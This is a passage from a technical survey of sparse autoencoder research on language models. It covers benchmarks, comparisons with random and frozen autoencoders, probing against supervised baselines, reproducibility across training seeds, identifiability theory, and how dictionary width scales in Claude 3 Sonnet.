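The methods that explained more variance also generally recovered the features better, so reconstruction error was somewhat useful for comparing them, even though high explained variance didn't guarantee good recovery. Every method scored higher with 100 active latents than with 20, although the true L0 is 34. This agrees with the finding that too few active latents do more harm than too many, but it doesn't show a best value near 34. A score based only on the closest column may also miss the damage at high L0, since many correct latents remain there alongside the bad ones.

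Artificial data can also show whether the tests used on real models are reliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checked the measures in SAEBench partly by comparing them with true feature recovery on artificial data. Two of them, which test whether removing selected latents changes what a classifier can detect, did so badly that the paper advises against using them. A version of the probing test was the most reliable, which gives some support to the probing results used to support an L0 of 200. But even that test was poor at distinguishing between variants of the same kind of autoencoder.

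## Trained autoencoders compared with random ones and with supervised probes

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge its autoencoders by indirect scores, such as how easy the latents are to explain or how well a single latent detects a concept. These scores mean little without a baseline. Gao and colleagues used single entries of the residual stream as a baseline, but an equally wide autoencoder that had little chance to learn features is a stricter one. Latents can also be compared with a supervised probe, a classifier trained on labelled examples.

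### Freezing half of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues made the stricter comparison on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, using autoencoders with 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They trained ordinary autoencoders and three restricted versions on the same 500 million tokens. The first restricted version has a frozen decoder, whose columns keep their random starting directions while the encoder learns. The second has a nearly frozen decoder, whose columns must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. The third has a frozen encoder, so each latent responds to a randomly chosen direction, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

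They used three tests besides explained variance. In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described a latent and then used the description to predict which of 100 passages activate it. Half of them do, so random guessing scores 0.5. In the probing test, a classifier had to detect a concept, such as the language of a text or someone's profession, from the single most relevant latent. Random guessing scores 0.5 here too.

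The causal editing test, called RAVEL, replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for another city, such as Tokyo. The model should then give Japan as the country Paris is in, but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

The paper's abstract reports near ties between the handicapped and ordinary autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But no single handicapped version achieved all three scores, as the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma show:

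| Test (L0 of 160) | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Nearly frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly at causal editing. The interpretability score and the 0.73 for causal editing both come from the nearly frozen decoder, which does worse at probing.

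The editing scores differ more than they appear to, because an edit with no effect would score about 0.5 overall, with 0 for changing the country and 1 for leaving the language alone. The fully trained autoencoder is 0.22 above that level and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it. On Llama, the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.53 and the handicapped ones 0.48 to 0.52, but these scores are close mainly because the edits hardly worked for any of them.

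In probing tests on Llama, the autoencoder with a nearly frozen decoder did almost as well as the fully trained one, scoring 0.75 against 0.77 with one latent and 0.85 against 0.87 with five. Korznikov and colleagues think that having many latents to choose from can inflate such scores, a problem that also affects Gao and colleagues' probes.

They also ran significance tests, using three training runs of each version. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, and in 41 of the 60 comparisons of single-latent probing and causal editing. So the word "match" in the abstract is too strong for many of the results. Still, the gaps are small for autoencoders with half of their directions fixed at random.

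### How random is a nearly frozen decoder?

A decoder column that must stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its starting direction can still learn a lot. If the column has length 1 and is at the limit, it is

$$w = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,u$$

where $s$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it. Gemma's activations have 2,304 entries, and in a space that large almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to $s$. Training can therefore choose $u$ to point almost exactly along the feature, which gives the column a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

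Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of an arbitrary feature having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is less than 1 in $10^{315}$. This practically rules out a column that matches such a feature exactly, but it doesn't rule out one that contains a large part of it. They also tried stricter limits. At 0.95, a column can still have a similarity of about 0.31 with a feature. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but single-latent probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

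In both frozen-decoder versions, the encoder could still learn. The interpretability and probing tests measure only when latents fire, which depends on the encoder. A latent with a perfect encoder row for French text and a meaningless decoder column would still do well on both tests. These scores are therefore poor evidence about decoder directions, but when a frozen decoder scores well, its latents may still respond to something real.

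The frozen encoder is a better test of what chance can produce. About 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, although each one fires when an activation lies far enough along a random direction. This probably happens because similar texts have similar activations, so a random direction can pick out a recognisable group of texts. A few interpretable latents are therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's own features.

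The idea for the nearly frozen decoder came from observing ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU autoencoder had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder columns were still close to their initial values. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that most of the reconstruction comes from learning how to combine nearly random directions. They describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

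### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained normal autoencoders on language models that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some copies, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They also used the models as they were before any training. As a control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared.

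They trained TopK autoencoders with $k = 32$ on all of these and had a language model explain 100 latents from each. The scores for random models were often similar to those for trained ones, especially for the larger models, while the noise control was close to chance.

Heap and colleagues found that latents from trained and random models differed in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random models, where many latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

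Such latents can still be accurate, because even a random network gives each token its own vector. A latent for the token "file" correctly describes something in the network, but it doesn't reveal anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve, or even increase, the sparse structure of their input. They also mention a study of chess-playing models, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. The difference may have been clearer there because chess concepts don't correspond to single tokens as neatly as many concepts in text do.

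Averaging the scores over latents can hide another problem. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of an autoencoder in which most latents detect particular two-token phrases while a few dense, meaningless ones do nearly all the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent, because the phrase latents are easy to explain and far outnumber the dense ones. They recommend also reporting an average that gives more weight to latents that fire often.

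### How reliable are the scores in SAEBench?

SAEBench combines many of these tests into a standard set, including probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL and the measure of absorption. It also has two tests that remove latents. Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data where all the doctors are men. The test removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that matter most for detecting one class, such as one profession, and checks whether classifiers for the other classes still work.

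*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examined how much these scores vary by chance. It ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder with different random seeds, then calculated how far apart the scores from two single runs must be before the difference is probably real.

| Test | Average score | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 5 data sets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
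| Probing with one latent, 113 data sets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues used the smaller probing test, where their scores of 0.69 and 0.72 differ by less than the 0.035 needed to trust a difference between two single results. Averaging over three runs makes their comparison more reliable, but the test with 113 data sets could have given a clearer result. Their gap in interpretability is larger than the 0.016 needed for that measure, if the noise is similar for their autoencoders, so full training probably makes latents somewhat easier to explain.

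A precise score can still measure the wrong thing, so the same paper also tested three kinds of measure on artificial data from SynthSAEBench, using 35 trained autoencoders and a "perfect" one built from the known features. Spurious correlation removal with 10 latents ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the trained ones. With 500 latents, the score had a correlation of −0.64 with how well the decoder columns matched the true directions, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. For targeted probe perturbation with 10 latents, this correlation was about zero. On Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training when the tests removed 500 latents.

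Probing did much better, with a correlation of 0.70 with the true match when it used one latent per feature. But probing accuracy can reach its ceiling long before the features are right. With 16 latents, it was above 0.99 for almost every trained autoencoder, although their average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Such a ceiling could also hide differences between trained and partly random autoencoders.

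Artificial data can't show whether automated interpretability and RAVEL are valid, because automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model. Most of the scores were also too noisy to compare similar designs. Across four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder, each trained three times, only 7 of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Many published improvements are about as small as the differences between these variants, so a single run of SAEBench is often not enough to confirm them.

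### Latents against probes trained with labels

To detect a known concept, researchers can collect labelled examples and train a linear probe on the whole activation. The probe has an advantage on examples like those it was trained on. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents might do better in harder conditions, because it should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 data sets. The hard conditions included few training examples, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. Latent-based probes sometimes did better on individual data sets. But adding them to a collection of ordinary methods, and using the data to choose among them all, gave no consistent improvement over the ordinary methods alone. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes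 these results as "substantially more negative" than the researchers' earlier ones.

The choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement with more positive studies. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that some of those studies combined latents over a whole text but compared them with a probe that used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probe use the whole text too, the latents lost much of their apparent advantage.

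Smith and colleagues published a more detailed test in March 2025. They wanted to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, even those containing a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the model's safety training. They trained on 4,046 prompts, with harmful ones from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. Another 3,850 prompts came from different sources and used jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to write a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

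The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. The best single latent was much worse. With five or more latents, the gap nearly closed on familiar prompts, but the classifiers transferred less well to new ones. The researchers had expected the opposite. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

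Using few latents was one problem, but the autoencoder's reconstructions had also lost information that mattered for recognising harmful intent. Smith and colleagues trained a full linear probe on the reconstruction of each activation. On familiar prompts, it did almost as well as a probe on the original activation. On new prompts, it scored 0.048 lower with the original Gemma Scope autoencoder and 0.039 lower after fine-tuning. A probe that scores 0.999 ranks about one pair in 1,000 wrongly, while one that scores 0.048 lower ranks about one in 20 wrongly.

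The latents helped the researchers clean up their data. One of the latents that best separated the two original data sets responded to question marks, which worked because Alpaca contained questions while the harmful examples were all instructions. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe more than it helped the latents. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an autoencoder, by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe responded to most strongly.

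The results are similar when the aim is to change a known behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Adding the average difference between activations for different languages scored 84.5, and the same method applied to the autoencoder's latents scored 42.3. The two scores come from different layers, so the autoencoder may not be responsible for the whole gap.

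After these and other negative results, the DeepMind team gave lower priority to research on improving sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues wrote that the field had probably invested too much in them, though they still expected autoencoders to be useful for some tasks, such as investigating unexplained failures.

### Does a detection test measure the right thing?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to using sparse probing as a test of autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce classifiers that transfer better than an ordinary probe. The experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether the latents are accurate.

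For example, a model might have a feature for requests that would cause physical danger and another for rude language, but none that matches the researchers' definition of "harmful". A perfect autoencoder would then have no latent for "harmful", while a linear probe could still learn the right mixture of features from labels. The autoencoder would perform worse than the probe even though it described the model correctly. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that an autoencoder that doesn't isolate the concepts people care about is less useful in practice, whatever the reason.

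Marks's objection doesn't apply to the loss in reconstruction. A perfect autoencoder would preserve the whole activation, so a full probe on its output should do as well as one on the original activation. Marks accepts poor reconstruction as evidence against sparse autoencoders in particular.

Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents. In an earlier experiment, he and his colleagues had a classifier that identified people's professions from short biographies but had learned to rely on gender. They removed the latents that seemed to represent gender. Unlike training an ordinary gender probe, this required no examples labelled by gender. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Marks says this makes him less confident that the method will work on harder problems, but he still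 thinks the basic argument is sound.

### Discovering concepts nobody has labelled

A supervised probe can only look for a concept that someone has already thought of. Peng and colleagues (2025) summarise what this means for sparse autoencoders in their title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. On this view, the negative results and the successes don't conflict, because most of the negative results come from tasks where the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

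Latents also don't need to be as reliable for discovery. A deception detector that misses cases because of absorption could be dangerous. But a latent that misses some cases can still help a researcher form a hypothesis about how two collections of text differ. The researcher can then test the hypothesis directly and discard it if it is wrong.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used latents in this way to analyse large collections of text. They fed each document to Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest activation of each of 65,536 latents in an existing autoencoder. The documents could come from any source because the aim was to learn about the text, not about Llama. Two of the researchers, Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, had also worked on DeepMind's negative results.

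In one task, they looked for differences between the answers of several language models. Latents that fired more often on one model's answers suggested hypotheses, and a language model then checked these against the answers themselves. One finding was that Grok-4 points out ambiguities in questions more often than nine other models. As baselines, they had a language model compare the answers directly and then summarise or group the differences it noticed. The hypotheses from latents generally turned out to describe larger differences, and finding them used fewer language-model tokens:

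| Comparison | With latents | Language-model baselines |
|---|---|---|
| One model against several others | 3.5 million | 25.3 and 27.5 million |
| A fine-tuned model against its original | 0.7 million | 1.3 and 1.7 million |
| Answers with and without a notice about testing or deployment | 7.4 million | 13.3 and 15.4 million |

These figures don't include training the autoencoder, because it already existed. The saving is largest when there are many models to compare, since the latents for each answer need to be computed only once.

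Jiang and colleagues also looked for properties that unexpectedly occur together. In data used to train the model Tulu 3, latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts were correlated with a latent for hope in the answers, because many answers to mathematical problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline had not found this pattern. When Jiang and colleagues wrote new prompts, Tulu 3 used the phrase too, even in answers to some programming questions, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never did. This test is good evidence for the discovery because it doesn't depend on the latents being right.

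Jiang and colleagues compared latents with text embeddings from OpenAI, Google and Qwen, and with keyword search, for finding documents with a given property. Latents generally did as well or better, especially on data similar to the chats used to train the autoencoder. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned a text about such loops, while the latents returned a text that repeated itself. But latents were more expensive than ordinary embeddings, and Jiang and colleagues note that absorption can still make them miss documents.

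These baselines did not include a partly random autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues' nearly frozen decoder also produced latents that were easy to explain, so it might suggest many of the same hypotheses. The results therefore show that latents can be useful for discovery, but not that they match Llama's own features. A comparison with an autoencoder with a frozen decoder would show how much the learned directions contribute.

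Natural language autoencoders are a newer alternative to sparse autoencoders for discovery. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built them from one language model that describes an activation in ordinary text and another that rebuilds the activation from the description. These autoencoders explain 60 to 80% of the variance and need no separate step to label latents, but the descriptions sometimes include false details.

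## Repeated training: do the same latents return?

Korznikov and colleagues held part of an autoencoder at random values to see how much training adds. A simpler way to look for the influence of chance is to train an ordinary autoencoder twice, starting from different random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If the latents are the language model's own features, both runs should produce the same latents, perhaps in a different order.

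In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. Paulo and Belrose then matched the two sets of latents one to one by cosine similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder columns. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

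Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia with two different random seeds, and only 42% of the latents were shared between the two runs. For autoencoders with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When the researchers added seven more seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents had no match in any of the other eight runs.

The shared latents are at least not left over from the starting weights. Suppose two matched columns each keep a similarity of $c$ with their own random start and otherwise point along the same feature. Their similarity with each other is then about $1 - c^2$, which reaches 0.7 only if $c$ is below 0.55. Shared columns have therefore moved much further from their starts than columns could in Korznikov and colleagues' nearly frozen decoder.

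Latents without a match were harder to explain on average, but some had very good explanations. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87, compared with an average of 0.72 for all latents.

Overlap between seeds fell when the autoencoder had more latents or a larger $k$, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope autoencoder started from the same seed, so similarities among those autoencoders may partly come from the shared seed.

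### When only one dictionary fits

A sparse decomposition is identifiable if every dictionary that fits the data has the same columns, apart from their order and length.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that a dictionary must match the true one, apart from order and scale, if it has the same size and rebuilds all the data exactly with $k$ active latents. This result requires that no activation has two different descriptions with at most $k$ active features each, and that the data contain enough different combinations of features.

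When $k = 1$, every activation lies on a line through one feature direction, so another dictionary that uses one latent at a time needs a column on each of those lines. When $k$ is larger, each activation lies in a space spanned by several directions, and identifying the individual directions requires comparing many such spaces.

Overlap between directions threatens the first condition. If two descriptions with $k$ latents give the same activation, subtracting one from the other leaves a weighted sum of up to $2k$ columns that equals zero. This can't happen if the largest cosine similarity between any two columns, $\mu$, satisfies

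$$\mu\,(2k-1) < 1$$

With $k = 32$, $\mu$ would have to be below 0.016, but two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.03. A dictionary can fail this test and still be unique. Strong overlap between columns is a bigger problem in practice. Real autoencoders don't reconstruct exactly, so replacing a column with a nearly parallel one may change the error too little to determine which one training produces.

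The second condition is also hard to meet. One of Hillar and Sommer's results uses $k + 1$ random examples of every possible combination of $k$ features. That is 2,240 examples for 16 features with three active, and about $10^{110}$ for 32,768 features with 32 active. Fewer examples may be enough, but many combinations never occur in real text.

A small example shows how the guarantee can fail. Suppose activations have two entries and two latents may be active at once. Dictionary A has columns $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 0.87)$, B has $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and C has $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, 0.87)$.

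| Activation | Latents in A | Latents in B | Latents in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.87) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| (0, 0.87) | 0.5 and 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

A and B both reconstruct every activation exactly, but no column in A has a similarity above 0.5 with any column in B, so none count as shared under the 0.7 rule. Both fit the TopK objective with $k = 2$ equally well, so which one training finds depends on the seed.

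An L1 penalty favours C in every run, because the latents add up to only 3 over the three activations in C, compared with 4.5 in both A and B. If the true features are those in A, every run gives the same wrong result. One activation along $(1, 0)$ would rule out B and C, because neither can rebuild it with positive latents. The ambiguity exists only because the first feature in A never occurs without the second.

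### What stays the same when latents change

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2. All had 16,384 latents and were trained on the same billion tokens. For every latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder column with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. They call a latent stable if it returned in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5%.

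| Autoencoder | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the matching rule ignores the encoder and lets several latents match the same one. In both sets of results, ReLU is more repeatable than TopK, and a small $k$ is more repeatable than a large one. The example with three dictionaries would predict ReLU's advantage, which comes with a worse reconstruction.

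Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite ranking on Pythia-160M. Their TopK autoencoders had an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched columns, among the highest of the seven designs they tested. Many latents could still fall below 0.7 with that average. The study also used the settings that gave each design its most consistent dictionary. Its ReLU autoencoders had more latents that were rarely active, which pulled their average down. Rare latents were also less consistent in the TopK autoencoders, where average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common.

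Unstable latents also seem to matter less in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for their lower frequency, yet this damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing the stable ones did. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatic explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Typical unstable latents respond to words that start with "Tor" or "Tro".

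These latents rarely return individually, but together they occupy a similar region of the activation space in every run. The main directions among one run's unstable columns describe another run's unstable columns almost as well as its own. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run divides the same region differently, as A and B do in the example.

A test of this idea used artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in one plane. The other 80 returned in nearly every run, while those in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. The unstable columns in GPT-2 effectively spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, which is a much weaker finding than if they shared a plane.

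As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most stable latents disappeared, but automatic explanations could still score highly. Repeated training can therefore help show a difference between trained and random models that explanation scores miss, as Heap and colleagues' experiments with random transformers would suggest.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that latents with many close neighbours returned more often on Pythia-70M, although they had expected the opposite, as the theory suggests that overlap between columns predicts instability. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so these weren't accidental matches with a neighbour. Crowding may do no harm because overlap creates ambiguity mainly between latents that are active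 together, and a latent hardly ever fired with its nearest neighbour in its own dictionary.

### More data helps, up to a point

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using four autoencoder designs and three language models. The table gives the share of latents on Gemma 2 2B that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

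| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction quality was close to the reference much earlier, usually by 25 million tokens. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations almost as well as a fully trained one while most of its latents still differ from the fully trained one's.

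These percentages probably overstate how well latents would survive a change of seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the latent has the same index in both autoencoders (2782 in one pair), which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights. The tables also don't compare two 500-million-token runs with different seeds, so it's unclear how high the share of returning latents could go.

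Other studies vary the seed and the amount of training together. With $k = 64$, Lim and colleagues found that among latents that returned in both of two other runs or in neither, the share that returned rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at a billion. With $k = 256$, half the number of dimensions in Pythia-70M's activations, only 3.4% of all latents were stable even at a billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

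This plateau is consistent with a theorem from Ghosh and colleagues, in which more data makes two runs agree if training finds the best solution and only one dictionary is best. If two dictionaries fit equally well, they will still fit equally well after training on more activations of the same kind.

### Training for repeatability

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, want a second run to give the same active latents as well as the same dictionary. The same dictionary doesn't guarantee the same active latents, because a dictionary with all the columns of A and B could describe $(0, 0.87)$ with either pair of columns.

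They changed TopK training in three ways. The first lets latents be negative and keeps the $k$ largest in absolute value, so that a direction and its opposite don't need separate latents. The second penalises overlap among columns that are likely to be active together. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that revises its choice of latents five times.

On artificial data with 4,096 features, all three changes together raised the average similarity between matched columns from 0.61 to 0.999. The test was kind to the new design, because the artificial features could be negative and plain TopK needs two latents for each of those. On Pythia-160M, with $k = 40$, the results were more modest:

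| Training | Similarity of columns | Overlap of active latents | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| Negative latents allowed | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| Plus overlap penalty | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| Plus five-step encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

The overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. A value of 0.40 means about 23 of 40 latents match, and 0.63 means about 31. Allowing negative latents was the only change that made Pythia's latents more repeatable. The full design reconstructed best, but its latents were slightly less repeatable than those of plain TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution.

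A smaller dictionary can also raise the percentage of latents that return. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared weights of TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that returned across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at $k = 40$ the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number that returned rose only from at most 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary would give much of the same benefit without the penalty.

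*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extended the Matryoshka loss so that every latent has its own place in the order. On Gemma 2 2B, this made the earliest latents more repeatable but lowered average repeatability.

### Products of the method or a sample of real features?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features a model really uses. But latents could also fail to return because the model has far more features than one dictionary can hold, and each run finds a different selection.

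Purely random selection doesn't fit the numbers. If every latent had a 42% chance of returning in any other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight others, whereas Paulo and Belrose found 35%. For selection to explain this, some features would have to be much easier to find than others, which is plausible because common features return more often. The GPT-2 results would then require at least 32,000 hard-to-find features, since each run has about 1,600 unstable latents and each of these returns in at most one run in 20. A model could well have that many features for word fragments.

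Paulo and Belrose found that wider autoencoders overlapped less between runs, which is harder to reconcile with this view. A wider dictionary should hold more of the reserve of features and so share more of them with the next run. The wider autoencoders may have needed more training to learn rare features.

Song and colleagues' artificial data show that low repeatability can have different causes. With 160 latents for 80 features, the best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77. Each run found the features, but the surplus latents differed. With 80 latents for 800 features, the similarity to the true features was 0.75 and the similarity between runs was 0.60. If each run had found 80 of the true features exactly, the similarity to the true features would have been 1. At least some latents were therefore inaccurate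 or mixed, as one would expect from hedging, and the runs were not just finding different selections of real features.

In a real model, reconstruction errors could help decide between the explanations when a latent appears in run A but not in run B. If the latent is a real feature that B missed, B's reconstruction error on the tokens where it fires should contain a clear component along the latent's column. If B has divided the same information differently, its reconstruction should already contain that component, spread over other latents. If B did miss the feature, one could remove the component from the language model's activation and check whether the output changes as expected from the latent's label.

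Gerasimov and colleagues came fairly close to this test by pooling latents from several runs. They removed near-duplicates, built a dictionary of the usual width from the latents that returned most often, and tuned it briefly. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder. A dictionary of the least repeatable latents did worse than a randomly initialized one given the same tuning. This suggests that most unstable latents add little that stable ones can't supply. But because the pooled dictionaries were no wider than the originals, the experiment doesn't show whether keeping both kinds would capture features that single runs missed.

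## Claude 3 Sonnet and two embedding models: which concepts does a wider dictionary gain?

Some latents may fail to reappear in a second run because the model has more features than the dictionary can hold. If so, a wider dictionary should contain some of the missing features. Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet suggested that wider dictionaries gain concepts roughly in order of how often those concepts occur in text. But wider dictionaries also split and recombine concepts that narrower ones already cover, which makes it harder to tell how much of the extra width goes to new concepts.

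### A frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the table, a latent is dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens.

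| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 12 million |

Some of the extra latents draw finer distinctions within a concept. The narrowest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the widest has eleven. Other extra latents cover new concepts. Both wider dictionaries have a group of latents for earthquakes, and nothing similar turned up in the narrowest.

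To check whether a concept had its own latent, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. For Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely have counted, and "mid-20th century physicists" would not have counted.

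By this test, even the widest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs. Sonnet can list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many areas.

Whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how often it appears in text. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), choosing names with few other meanings. They counted how often each name appears in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. Elements named often almost always had a latent, and those named rarely did not.

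Each dictionary has a frequency at which a concept is 50% likely to have a latent. In all three, this threshold was slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

For the widest dictionary, that means roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens should therefore need about a billion live latents. They suggest this could be related to Zipf's law, by which the $i$-th most common item occurs about $1/i$ as often as the most common one. A dictionary with ten times as many latents would then include concepts ten times rarer.

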